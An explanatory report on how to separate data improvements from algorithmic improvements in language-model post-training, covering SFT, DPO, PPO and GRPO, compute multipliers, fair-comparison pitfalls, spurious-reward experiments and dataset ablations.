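# Separating data improvements from algorithmic improvements in post-training gains

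## What goes into a post-training gain?

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after its general pretraining on large text collections. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The resulting base model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, describes it as everything that turns this predictor into something that behaves.

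Developers now use post-training to make models reason at length before they answer, write and test software, and search the web. This training also greatly raises scores on mathematics and coding tests. Some of that rise comes from better training methods, and some from better training material, such as harder problems, cleaner worked examples and more reliable grading. A data improvement is a gain from changing what the model trains on while the update rule stays fixed. An algorithmic improvement is a gain from changing how the model updates, or how the run uses the model's own answers, while the training material stays fixed. People who forecast AI progress want to know the size of each, because datasets and ideas take different resources to produce and copy.

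Two openly documented recipes show what a post-training run contains. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The reasoning version was trained on worked examples, then on preferences, then with reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that starts with worked examples, continues with six stages of reinforcement learning, and ends with preferences.

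### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. In the notation of Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of these methods, the training maximises

$$J_{\text{SFT}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the example answer with $|y|$ tokens, $D$ the collection of examples, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$. Training goes through the answer token by token and raises the probability that the model gives to each one. It does this in the same way for sloppy and careful answers, so the result depends a lot on who wrote $D$.

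For the smaller Olmo 3 model, $D$ contained about 2.27 million examples, and other reasoning models wrote most of the answers. QwQ-32B supplied reasoning traces (the steps a model writes out before its final answer) for mathematics and code, and DeepSeek R1 supplied them for chat and safety. Training a student model on a stronger teacher's outputs is called distillation. Ettinger and colleagues then removed unfinished traces, code that failed its tests and repetitive answers. The prompts, the traces and the filtering all count as data.

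The algorithm at this stage consists of the loss function, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the examples. The Olmo team made two passes, tried several learning rates, and merged two saved versions of the model from runs at different rates. One setting in Rufus-Air changes the loss but has much the same effect as changing the data. Chang and colleagues count only the assistant's own tokens in the loss, which leaves 27.0 billion of 44.5 billion tokens. The other tokens still serve as context, but the model no longer learns to reproduce them.

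Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps the SFT loss and changes the author of the answers. The model that came out of SFT, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, writes several answers to each prompt, a grader checks them, and training continues on the correct ones:

$$J_{\text{RFT}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\mathbb{1}(y\text{ correct})\,\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

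The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong answers have no effect. The method needs prompts and a grader but no teacher. In an online variant, the current model generates the answers, so the training set changes as the model does.

### Training on preferences

Many requests have no single right answer that someone could write down, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences. People rank several answers to a prompt, typically four to nine, and developers fit a reward model to the rankings. The reward model is a separate network that scores each answer, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

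Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and without the reinforcement learning. It takes a prompt with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the new model drifts from it, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. At the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and $\sigma$ gives one half. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was under the reference model and the rejected answer becomes less likely. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order affect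 the update most. DPO generates no new answers during training. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that this saves work that RLHF in its usual form requires.

The data here are the prompts, the answers and the labels that mark one answer as better. The labels need not come from people. Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs without anyone judging them individually. They always took the preferred answer from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion, so the gap in ability between the models served as the label. The algorithm consists of the DPO loss, the value of $\beta$, the reference model, the learning rate and the stopping point.

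### Reinforcement learning with graded tasks

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts. For each prompt in a batch, the model writes one or more rollouts, each a complete answer or sequence of actions. A grader scores the rollouts, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then starts on the next batch. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this on-policy learning. They use off-policy learning for training on answers that the current model did not write, as in SFT.

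The data for this stage come as environments, each consisting of prompts, any tools or software the model acts on, and a grader. For a school mathematics problem, the environment may be just a question, a reference answer and a short program to compare the model's answer with the reference. A coding agent needs a sandboxed computer to run its code and tests to check the result. Ettinger and colleagues used about 105,000 prompts with a different grader for each domain: algebra software to compare mathematical answers, test cases for code, small functions to check whether an answer follows its instructions, and a language model to score chat answers between 0 and 1.

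Building graders can take as much work as writing prompts. For many of its coding problems, the Olmo team had models rewrite the problem and write a solution and tests. The team kept a problem only if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests it failed. For Rufus-Air, a teacher model wrote instructions with two to six constraints each, and a Python function to check each constraint.

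On the algorithm side, the main difficulty is credit. A grader typically returns one number for an answer that may run to thousands of tokens, and the update has to turn that number into a push on each token. The size and direction of the push depend on the advantage, an estimate of how much better things went than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual method in RLHF, trains a second network for this purpose. This value model predicts the eventual score from a partial answer, and the advantage $A_t$ measures the outcome against that prediction. For each token PPO then maximises

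$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the token's current probability with its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the model that generated the rollout. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the token has a positive advantage, the objective stops favoring further increases once the token is 1.2 times as likely as it was under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. In RLHF the score usually also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

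The value model is often about as large as the language model itself, which makes PPO expensive to run. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops it. The model answers the same prompt $G$ times, and each answer's score $r_i$ competes with the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one of four answers is correct and the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, and PPO's clipping applies as before. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. Because GRPO compares answers only with others in the same group, it often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, as *Reinforcement Learning from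 Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

Much algorithmic work consists of small fixes to these formulas. Ettinger and colleagues list seven changes to GRPO. One is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of 16 with a single correct answer, the division gives that answer an advantage of 3.9, against 1.0 in an evenly split group, so very hard and very easy questions carry extra weight. Another is to average the loss over all tokens in the batch, because averaging within each answer first makes a token in a long answer count for less. They also raised the upper clipping limit and removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

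A post-training gain also depends on how the training system is implemented. In their mathematics and science stage, Chang and colleagues drew 256 prompts with 16 answers each and split the resulting 4,096 rollouts into two updates. The first update changes the model, so the second trains it on slightly outdated answers, and the loss has to correct for that. Rufus-Air generated its rollouts with 8-bit numbers to save time but trained with 16-bit numbers, so the generation and training programs give slightly different probabilities to the same token. To limit the effect of such mismatches, both teams multiply the loss by the token's probability in the training program divided by its probability in the program that generated the rollout, and they cap this ratio.

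Better batching can reduce the compute a run needs without changing the loss or the data. Olmo's rollouts averaged about 14,600 tokens against a limit of 32,000. Waiting for the longest answer in every batch would have wasted up to 54% of the compute for generation. The team instead filled each slot with a new prompt as soon as an answer finished. This counts as an algorithmic improvement because it concerns how the run handles rollouts.

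### Where the line between data and algorithm runs

All five methods are versions of one update. *DeepSeekMath* writes it, in slightly different symbols, as

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}w(x,y,t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

where $w$ is the weight on each token: positive to make it more likely, negative to make it less likely.

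| Method | Who writes the answers | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or other models | Always 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model as it stood after SFT | 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 |
| DPO | Whoever wrote the fixed set of pairs | Positive for the preferred answer, negative for the rejected one |
| PPO | The model in training | Clipped ratio times an advantage from a value model |
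| GRPO | The model in training | Clipped ratio times an advantage relative to the group, plus any drift penalty |

*DeepSeekMath* divides the update into a data source, a reward function, and an algorithm that turns both into the weight. This suggests a simple classification in which prompts, supplied answers and graders are data, and whatever else determines the weight is algorithm. The classification works well for SFT but breaks down in RL, because the model writes the rollouts it trains on, and any change to the update rule also changes later rollouts. The definitions above therefore stipulate that environments are data and the handling of rollouts is algorithm. A filter that picks prompts by the model's current success rate could still reasonably be classified as either.

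The base model also contributes to the gain. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) treats the base model, the reward function and the prompt set as the three components of an RL run, and leaves out the choice of algorithm. In GRPO, if the grader only marks answers right or wrong, a prompt that the model never solves always produces zero advantage. The same environments and algorithm can therefore help one base model a lot and another hardly at all.

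Developers rarely report the gains from data and algorithms separately. Chang and colleagues give the change in score for each stage of Rufus-Air, and write that they deliberately keep data and method together within a stage. This is useful to a team that wants to rebuild the recipe, but it does not show how much the same prompts would have achieved with a simpler algorithm.

### Effective compute and the compute multiplier

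Benchmark points are an awkward unit for comparing recipes, since a rise from 40% to 50% may be much easier than one from 85% to 95%. Researchers often convert gains into compute instead. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains the conversion with a curve of capability against training compute. Better software shifts the curve to the left, so the same capability takes less compute. The size of the shift is the compute multiplier, also called the compute-equivalent gain:

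$$M(s)=\frac{C_{\text{old}}(s)}{C_{\text{new}}(s)}$$

where $C(s)$ is the training compute that a recipe needs to reach score $s$. Effective compute is the multiplier times the compute actually spent.

If an old recipe needs 10 units of compute to reach some score and a new recipe needs 2, the new recipe's compute multiplier is 5. A 2-unit run of the new recipe has an effective compute of 10 units because it reaches the same score as a 10-unit run of the old one.

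Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the term "compute multiplier" in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. In his example, a multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei measures gains in money and notes that new generations of hardware have the same effect. Epoch AI measures gains in training compute, which excludes savings from cheaper chips but doesn't separate algorithmic improvements from data improvements.

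The multiplier of 5 alone doesn't show whether the gain came from the data or the algorithm. Suppose the old recipe ran GRPO on problems scraped from the web, some with wrong reference answers. One team keeps GRPO and replaces the problems with carefully checked ones. Another keeps the scraped problems and fixes the advantage estimate. A third does some of each. If all three now reach the score with 2 units instead of 10, they all have a multiplier of 5, even though the first team changed only the data.

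The multiplier can also depend on the score at which it is measured. If reaching a higher score takes 100 units of compute under the old recipe and 10 under the new one, the multiplier at that score is 10. Epoch AI likewise notes that the two curves in its own picture need not be parallel. If the old recipe levels off below the score in question, no amount of compute will reach that score, and the multiplier has no finite value.

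A multiplier for a whole recipe doesn't show how much of the gain came from the data and how much from the algorithm. Separating the two requires experiments that vary one while holding the other fixed, and these are expensive at full scale. Ettinger and colleagues report that RL runs were too long and too costly for them to test every combination of datasets and algorithmic choices. They compared datasets in separate runs of 500 to 1,000 steps and tested changes to the algorithm mostly on mathematics.

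There is also the question of what should count as algorithmic progress. This is a matter of convention, so no experiment can settle it. Even a developer who knew exactly how much of a fivefold saving came from better problems would have to choose whether to call the saving algorithmic progress, as is common, or use the wider term "software progress", which Epoch AI prefers.

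## What must a fair comparison hold fixed?

To isolate the effect of the data or the algorithm, an experiment needs two training runs that differ only in that one factor. If a model trained on new prompts scores 5 percentage points higher than one trained on the old prompts, the new prompts may be better. But the higher-scoring model may also have had a lucky test run, a longer token limit, a better learning rate, more compute or a different base model.

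### Random seeds

A language model usually picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so its score varies between runs of the same test. The random seed is the number that starts these random choices. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores vary when only the seed changes. They ran each of nine open models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times on three mathematics tests: AIME 2024 (30 contest problems), AMC 2023 (40 contest problems) and MATH-500 (500 problems). They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the worst instability on the two small contests, where one problem is worth 3.3 points (AIME) or 2.5 points (AMC).

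Suppose a model's score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across seeds. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a 5-point lead is very weak evidence that one model is better. Averaging ten runs per model reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 2.2 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests.

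Repeating a test does not add problems to it, so a model that is really better at these 30 problems may be no better at another 30. Repeating the test also does not show how much the training run depended on chance. To measure that, a team has to train the model again with another seed, which takes as much compute as the first run.

### Sampling settings and answer format

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature moved a model's average score by up to 15 percentage points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. Hardware also mattered, with one 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME score varying by up to 8 percentage points across five computing clusters. Another model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another. A low limit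 on answer length also lowers scores, because it cuts the model off before it reaches an answer. This can hide the gain from new data that teach the model to reason at greater length.

A change in answer format can look even more like learning. A base model may solve a problem but write the answer where the grader doesn't check. A little RL fixes this, and the score jumps. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, does much worse with the official chat template (the fixed text that marks whose turn it is) than without it. Much of the model's apparent gain from RL only brought it up to the score it had reached without the template before training.

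A fair comparison must test the model in the same way before and after training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared RL papers with official or standardized results for the same models. In most of the papers the starting score was too low, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the correctly tested base model. In one of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with deliberately bad grading. They reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. One training run raised the score by 21.4 percentage points to 70.8%, which is only 6.5 points above the higher baseline. That smaller figure isn't a fair measure of the gain either, because the better test set-up might also have raised the trained model's score.

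### Which published gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for a range of published models. They used one evaluation program and one type of hardware, and ran ten seeds for the small contests and three for the larger tests. The table gives some of the average scores.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
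| + RL: Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| + RL: DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| + RL: Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (starting model) | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| + SFT: OpenThinker | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |
| + SFT: OpenThinker2 | 53.0 | 41.0 | 81.6 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 pp, but the re-evaluation found no significant improvement. On AIME 2024, Open-RS2 led by 2.6 pp, with a standard error of about 2.9 pp, and DeepScaleR led by 8.3 pp, with a standard error of about 2.6 pp. DeepScaleR was the only RL model in this group with a robust gain across tests. RL helped more when it started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not learned from a stronger model's reasoning traces. But even these gains on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025, and Hochlehnert and colleagues interpreted this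 as overfitting.

The SFT models improved on both contests, and Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that SFT on reasoning traces generalizes better than current RL. This seems right for these published models, but it is much weaker as a comparison of the two algorithms, because some of SFT's apparent advantage comes from the teacher's data. OpenThinker learned from traces written by DeepSeek R1, a far stronger model, while the RL models learned from their own answers. The starting models also differed, and R1-Distill had already been through SFT on R1's traces before its RL began.

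### Unequal tuning

Identical test settings can favor one of two models, so Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model separately. The same problem arises in training, which has more settings. A team that invents a method usually tries many learning rates and batch sizes for it, but may run the older method only once, with the values from its original paper. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite earlier work in two other areas of machine learning, continual learning and active learning, where simple, well-tuned baselines beat months of published progress.

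The arm that gets more tuning trials tends to report a higher score even if the settings make no difference. If ten equally good settings are each tested once, and scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best score will on average be about 7.7 points above the true value. To avoid this, a team can give both arms the same number of trials, choose the settings on one set of problems, and report scores from another set with new seeds.

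Tuning also makes it harder to separate data from algorithm. A learning rate that suits short, clean answers may be wrong for long reasoning traces. Keeping the old rate may therefore make the new data look worse than it is, but searching for a new one is, strictly speaking, a change to the algorithm. A reasonable compromise is to run the same learning rate search on each dataset, use the best rate found for each, and report the difference as the gain from the data with tuned training.

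### What "equal budget" can mean

Two runs can have the same number of prompts, rollouts, training tokens or optimizer steps (updates to the weights), or the same total compute. Compute is usually counted in FLOP (floating-point arithmetic operations). Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and generation takes about 2.

For example, suppose each batch has 128 prompts with 16 rollouts each, the batch size *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used for a 7-billion-parameter model. Suppose also that rollouts average 1,000 tokens and that training lasts 100 batches with one update per batch. Run A trains on all 16 rollouts per prompt. Run B also generates 16 but trains on only 4, and run C generates only 4.

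| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 12,800 | 12,800 | 12,800 |
| Optimizer steps | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rollouts | 204,800 | 204,800 | 51,200 |
| Tokens trained on | 205 million | 51 million | 51 million |
| Total FLOP | 11.5 × 10¹⁸ | 5.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ |

All three runs match on prompts and optimizer steps, but A uses four times as much compute as C. If A scores 3 percentage points higher than C, a paper could truthfully report a gain at equal steps. But with A's compute, C could run for 400 batches and might then score higher than A. A and B match on rollouts but differ by a factor of 2.3 in compute. A comparison of GRPO with rejection sampling has the same problem, because rejection sampling discards its wrong answers before training.

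The right quantity to match depends on what is scarce. A team with only a few thousand good problems should match the number of prompts, to see which method gets more out of each one. A team that pays mainly for hardware should match FLOP. For agents that spend most of their time waiting for software to run, the number of rollouts may be the better measure. Plotting each method's score against several of these quantities, at more than one model size, is more informative than picking one, since rankings can reverse as models get larger.

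An experiment by Shao and colleagues shows how budgets can differ by accident. To find out what GRPO's clipping contributes, they removed it in three ways: switching it off in the code, enlarging each update to use the whole batch of rollouts, and shrinking the batch to the size of one update. The last two work because, with a single update per batch, the model being updated is still the one that generated the rollouts, so there is nothing to clip. But enlarging each update also reduces the number of updates made from a given number of rollouts, while shrinking the batch means that the same number of updates uses fewer rollouts.

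### The base model as a third factor

Even if two runs match in all these respects, the result may hold only for the base model they started from. Shao and colleagues demonstrated this by training models with GRPO on mathematics problems and varying what earned a reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 pp on MATH-500 with correct reference answers, 27.1 pp when the reference was the most common of its own 64 attempts, 24.1 pp when only a particular wrong answer earned a reward, and 13.8 pp when any answer in the required box did. It still gained 21.4 pp when a coin flip decided whether each answer earned a reward.

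The wrong-answer reward also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but spurious rewards nearly always left the performance of Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models flat or reduced it. This report counts graders as data, so this is a data comparison whose result depends on the base model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct grading seems to add only 7.7 percentage points more than coin-flip grading. On OLMo 2, only correct grading produced a significant gain.

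Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to a behavior the Qwen mathematics models already had before RL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code, which it could not run, in 65% of its answers. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share with code to around 90% or more. Without any training, a prompt that made every answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python also raised the model's score, from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

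A coin-flip reward favors no answer, so it isn't obvious why it should strengthen any habit. In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping. With the usual limit of 20% either way, the upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.85 is 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping never stops an upward push on that token, but it can stop a downward push at 0.68. Random pushes therefore tend to make likely tokens likelier.

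Researchers have challenged both this explanation and the result:

- *The algorithm.* Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left performance flat under two other RL algorithms, RLOO and REBEL. Under PPO and GRPO, performance could move considerably in either direction.
- *Clipping.* Chen and colleagues found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In their runs, scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Shao and colleagues had seen reliable gains only with clipping, though they also note that their runs without it varied a lot by seed.
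- *Memorized answers.* Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer test the rate was zero for both.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards led to steady improvement on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers caused performance to collapse. The researchers conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from recalling memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this with an account of which layers in Qwen switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, the arithmetic test also differs from MATH-500 in using long calculations with decimal answers and a graded reward instead of a right-or-wrong one, so a habit that helps on contest problems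 might not help there.

Chen and colleagues argue that memorization can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards, while a smaller and possibly contaminated Qwen mathematics model failed to make similar gains. But they also report signs of contamination in both the Llama model's base model and its teacher. Their results therefore suggest that contamination isn't enough to produce the gains, but don't settle whether it is necessary. They propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that already gets most answers right. This helps explain why strong models stay stable, but not why they improve.

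The most useful later result is that the gains from random rewards depended on the prompts. Clay and colleagues reproduced the gains by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems. When they used 10,000 varied chat prompts instead, the model barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. They also trained an OLMo 3 model with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86% to about 32%. Their explanation is that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which helps only if it tends to be right. *Mirage or Method?* likewise concludes that such surprising results depend on how well the base model can already do the task.

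A comparison of data or algorithms should use several base models from different families and include a run with random rewards as a control. If the control gains nearly as much as the real method, most of the gain doesn't depend on the grader. The difference between their gains only roughly measures what correct grading adds, because the two runs may improve in different ways. With correct rewards, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first wrote more code, then wrote less as it got better at reasoning in words.

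### Equal task training before the comparison

Base models also differ in how much they have trained on the kind of task in a test. A model that has seen thousands of multiple-choice questions will do better on a multiple-choice exam even if none of the exam's questions were among them. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish this from cheating and propose giving every model the same training on the task before comparing them.

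They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and fitted

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $c_e$ is the point at which a model begins to do better than guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. It was about 7 pp on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and 19 pp on GSM8K.

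They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, so the newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant. In the GSM8K rankings, the average model moved by 7.7 places and one moved by 21. The apparent progress in performance per unit of compute since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its earlier size.

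Release date is only a proxy for task practice, since developers rarely publish their pretraining data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore fine-tuned older models on the task data. This gave the models an advantage over untreated copies similar to the one newer models had. The advantage disappeared when both groups then received the full task training. In another check, newer models had no advantage on the tests ARC and HellaSwag until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. This suggests that the advantage comes more from practice with the format than from leaked questions.

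The method separates the advantage a model gets from earlier practice at a task from any advantage that remains once all models have practiced enough. Before a comparison of two RL algorithms, it could bring different base models closer to the same starting point. If one algorithm's lead then shrinks, part of that lead probably came from teaching the model the format or type of task. The method doesn't suit a comparison in which task training is itself the improvement being studied, because the extra practice would remove its effect. It also needs a lot of suitable data, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge may be expensive or unavailable. They also acknowledge that the method may fail to correct for a developer's private task data.

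*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the fine-tuning examples with RL at test time, so it needs no separate training set. Model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, a related mathematics test, agreed much better after this training than before. However, RL may not prepare all models equally. Shao and colleagues tried an earlier form of test-time RL that rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. It consistently helped Qwen models but often did nothing for other families.

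## How much changes when only the data changes?

The effect of data is easiest to study on its own in supervised fine-tuning, because the model does not write its own training examples. In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments while building a public dataset for reasoning models.

In their main experiments, Guha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples, each containing a question and a teacher model's reasoning trace and answer. The score was the average over eight tests: three in mathematics, three in coding and two in science. They compared options for one data choice at a time, in this order: where to get questions, how many sources to mix, which questions to keep, how many answers to collect for each, which answers to keep, and which teacher to use. They generally carried the best option at each step into the next,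 and they repeated the process separately for coding, mathematics and science questions.

### What mattered at a fixed dataset size

The table shows what each choice was worth, in percentage points on the eight-test average.

| Choice | Comparison | Coding questions | Mathematics questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question source | Best source against worst | 17.2 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
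| Mixing | Best mix against 16 sources | 4.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Question filter | Best filter against random choice | 3.3 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Answers per question | 16 against 1 | 1.5 | −1.6 | 1.2 |
| Answer verification | Checking by a GPT model against random choice | 0.9 | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| Teacher | QwQ-32B against DeepSeek-R1 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

**Question source.** Of 27 sources of coding questions, training on "code golf" puzzles, which ask for the shortest possible program, gave the highest average score, 38.8%. The lowest was 21.6%, from exercises in writing database queries. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers in both cases. The 17.2-point gap overstates the likely gain from choosing a source carefully, since few people would train a general reasoning model on database queries alone. The median coding source gave an average of 33.4%, 5.4 points below the best.

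The original model averaged about 31.2% on the same eight tests, based on the scores Guha and colleagues give for it. Training on six of the 27 coding sources left it below that. One reason is that training on one subject can lower scores on another. After training on the best mathematics source, the model's average on the coding tests fell from 17.3% to 12.4%.

It made little difference whether people or models had written the questions. Models trained on the two best mathematics sources, one written largely by a language model and the other by people, scored 58.8% and 58.5% on the mathematics tests.

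Using one or two question sources worked better than using 16. Guha and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than diversity, but the experiment doesn't quite separate the two. They added sources in order of rank, so each addition made the mix more diverse but brought in weaker questions. A fair test of diversity would mix sources of equal quality.

**Question filter.** The best filter for mathematics and science questions had a small GPT model answer every question and kept those with the longest answers. The best filter for coding questions had a GPT model rate the difficulty of each question and kept the hardest. Filtering the coding questions this way raised scores on the mathematics and science tests by about 6 points each, but did not help on the coding tests, where the model scored 27.7%, against 28.6% with randomly chosen questions. The same difficulty filter made almost no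 difference when applied to mathematics questions (35.5% against 35.2%) or science questions (33.5% against 33.8%).

The choice of filtering model could also make a large difference. Selecting mathematics questions by answer length gave an average of 41.9% when GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers and 6.8% when GPT-4o-mini did.

**Answers per question.** With the total fixed at 31,600 examples, collecting 16 answers per question leaves room for fewer than 2,000 different questions. The model did about as well when trained on these as on 31,600 questions with one answer each. Extra answers therefore didn't improve a dataset of fixed size, but good questions are scarce, and collecting 16 answers to each gives a team 16 times as many examples. Guha and colleagues chose 16 answers for this reason, even for mathematics, where one answer per question had scored slightly higher.

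Filtering out answers that failed verification brought little or no benefit in experiments by Guha and colleagues. They generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and sampled 31,600 of those that passed. Using a GPT model as the filter made little difference to coding scores and slightly lowered those for mathematics and science. In a separate experiment with 16,000 coding examples, they kept only the Python answers that passed automatically written tests. The resulting model scored 36.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 38.5% for a model trained on an unfiltered sample.

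The effect of verifying answers may depend on the size of the student model. On an earlier dataset, verification lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 62.1% to 64.5%. Filtering out wrong answers also tends to remove hard questions, which may be why verification can lower scores.

QwQ-32B was the best teacher model for all three subjects, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scored higher on several of the tests, by 23 points in one case. In a second comparison, in the paper's appendix, R1's students scored lower, which widened QwQ's lead to 6.2 points in coding and 3.6 in mathematics. A poor choice of teacher lowered scores far more. Students of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, averaged between 21.7% and 30.6%, below the original model's score.

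Differences of about a point in these results mean little. The standard errors that Guha and colleagues report, mostly 0.3 to 0.6 points, reflect repeated tests but not repeated training. Two of their steps include the same recipe, which uses 31,600 examples from the single best source. Its average score went from 38.8% to 39.9% for coding, from 38.1% to 37.6% for mathematics, and from 34.3% to 33.6% for science. On this evidence, the effects of source, question filter and teacher are real, but the small effects of verification and of multiple answers could easily be noise.

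Picking the winner at each step also favors lucky results. As a check, Guha and colleagues set aside four tests until the end. Their final model scored highest on three of the four among open-data models of its size.

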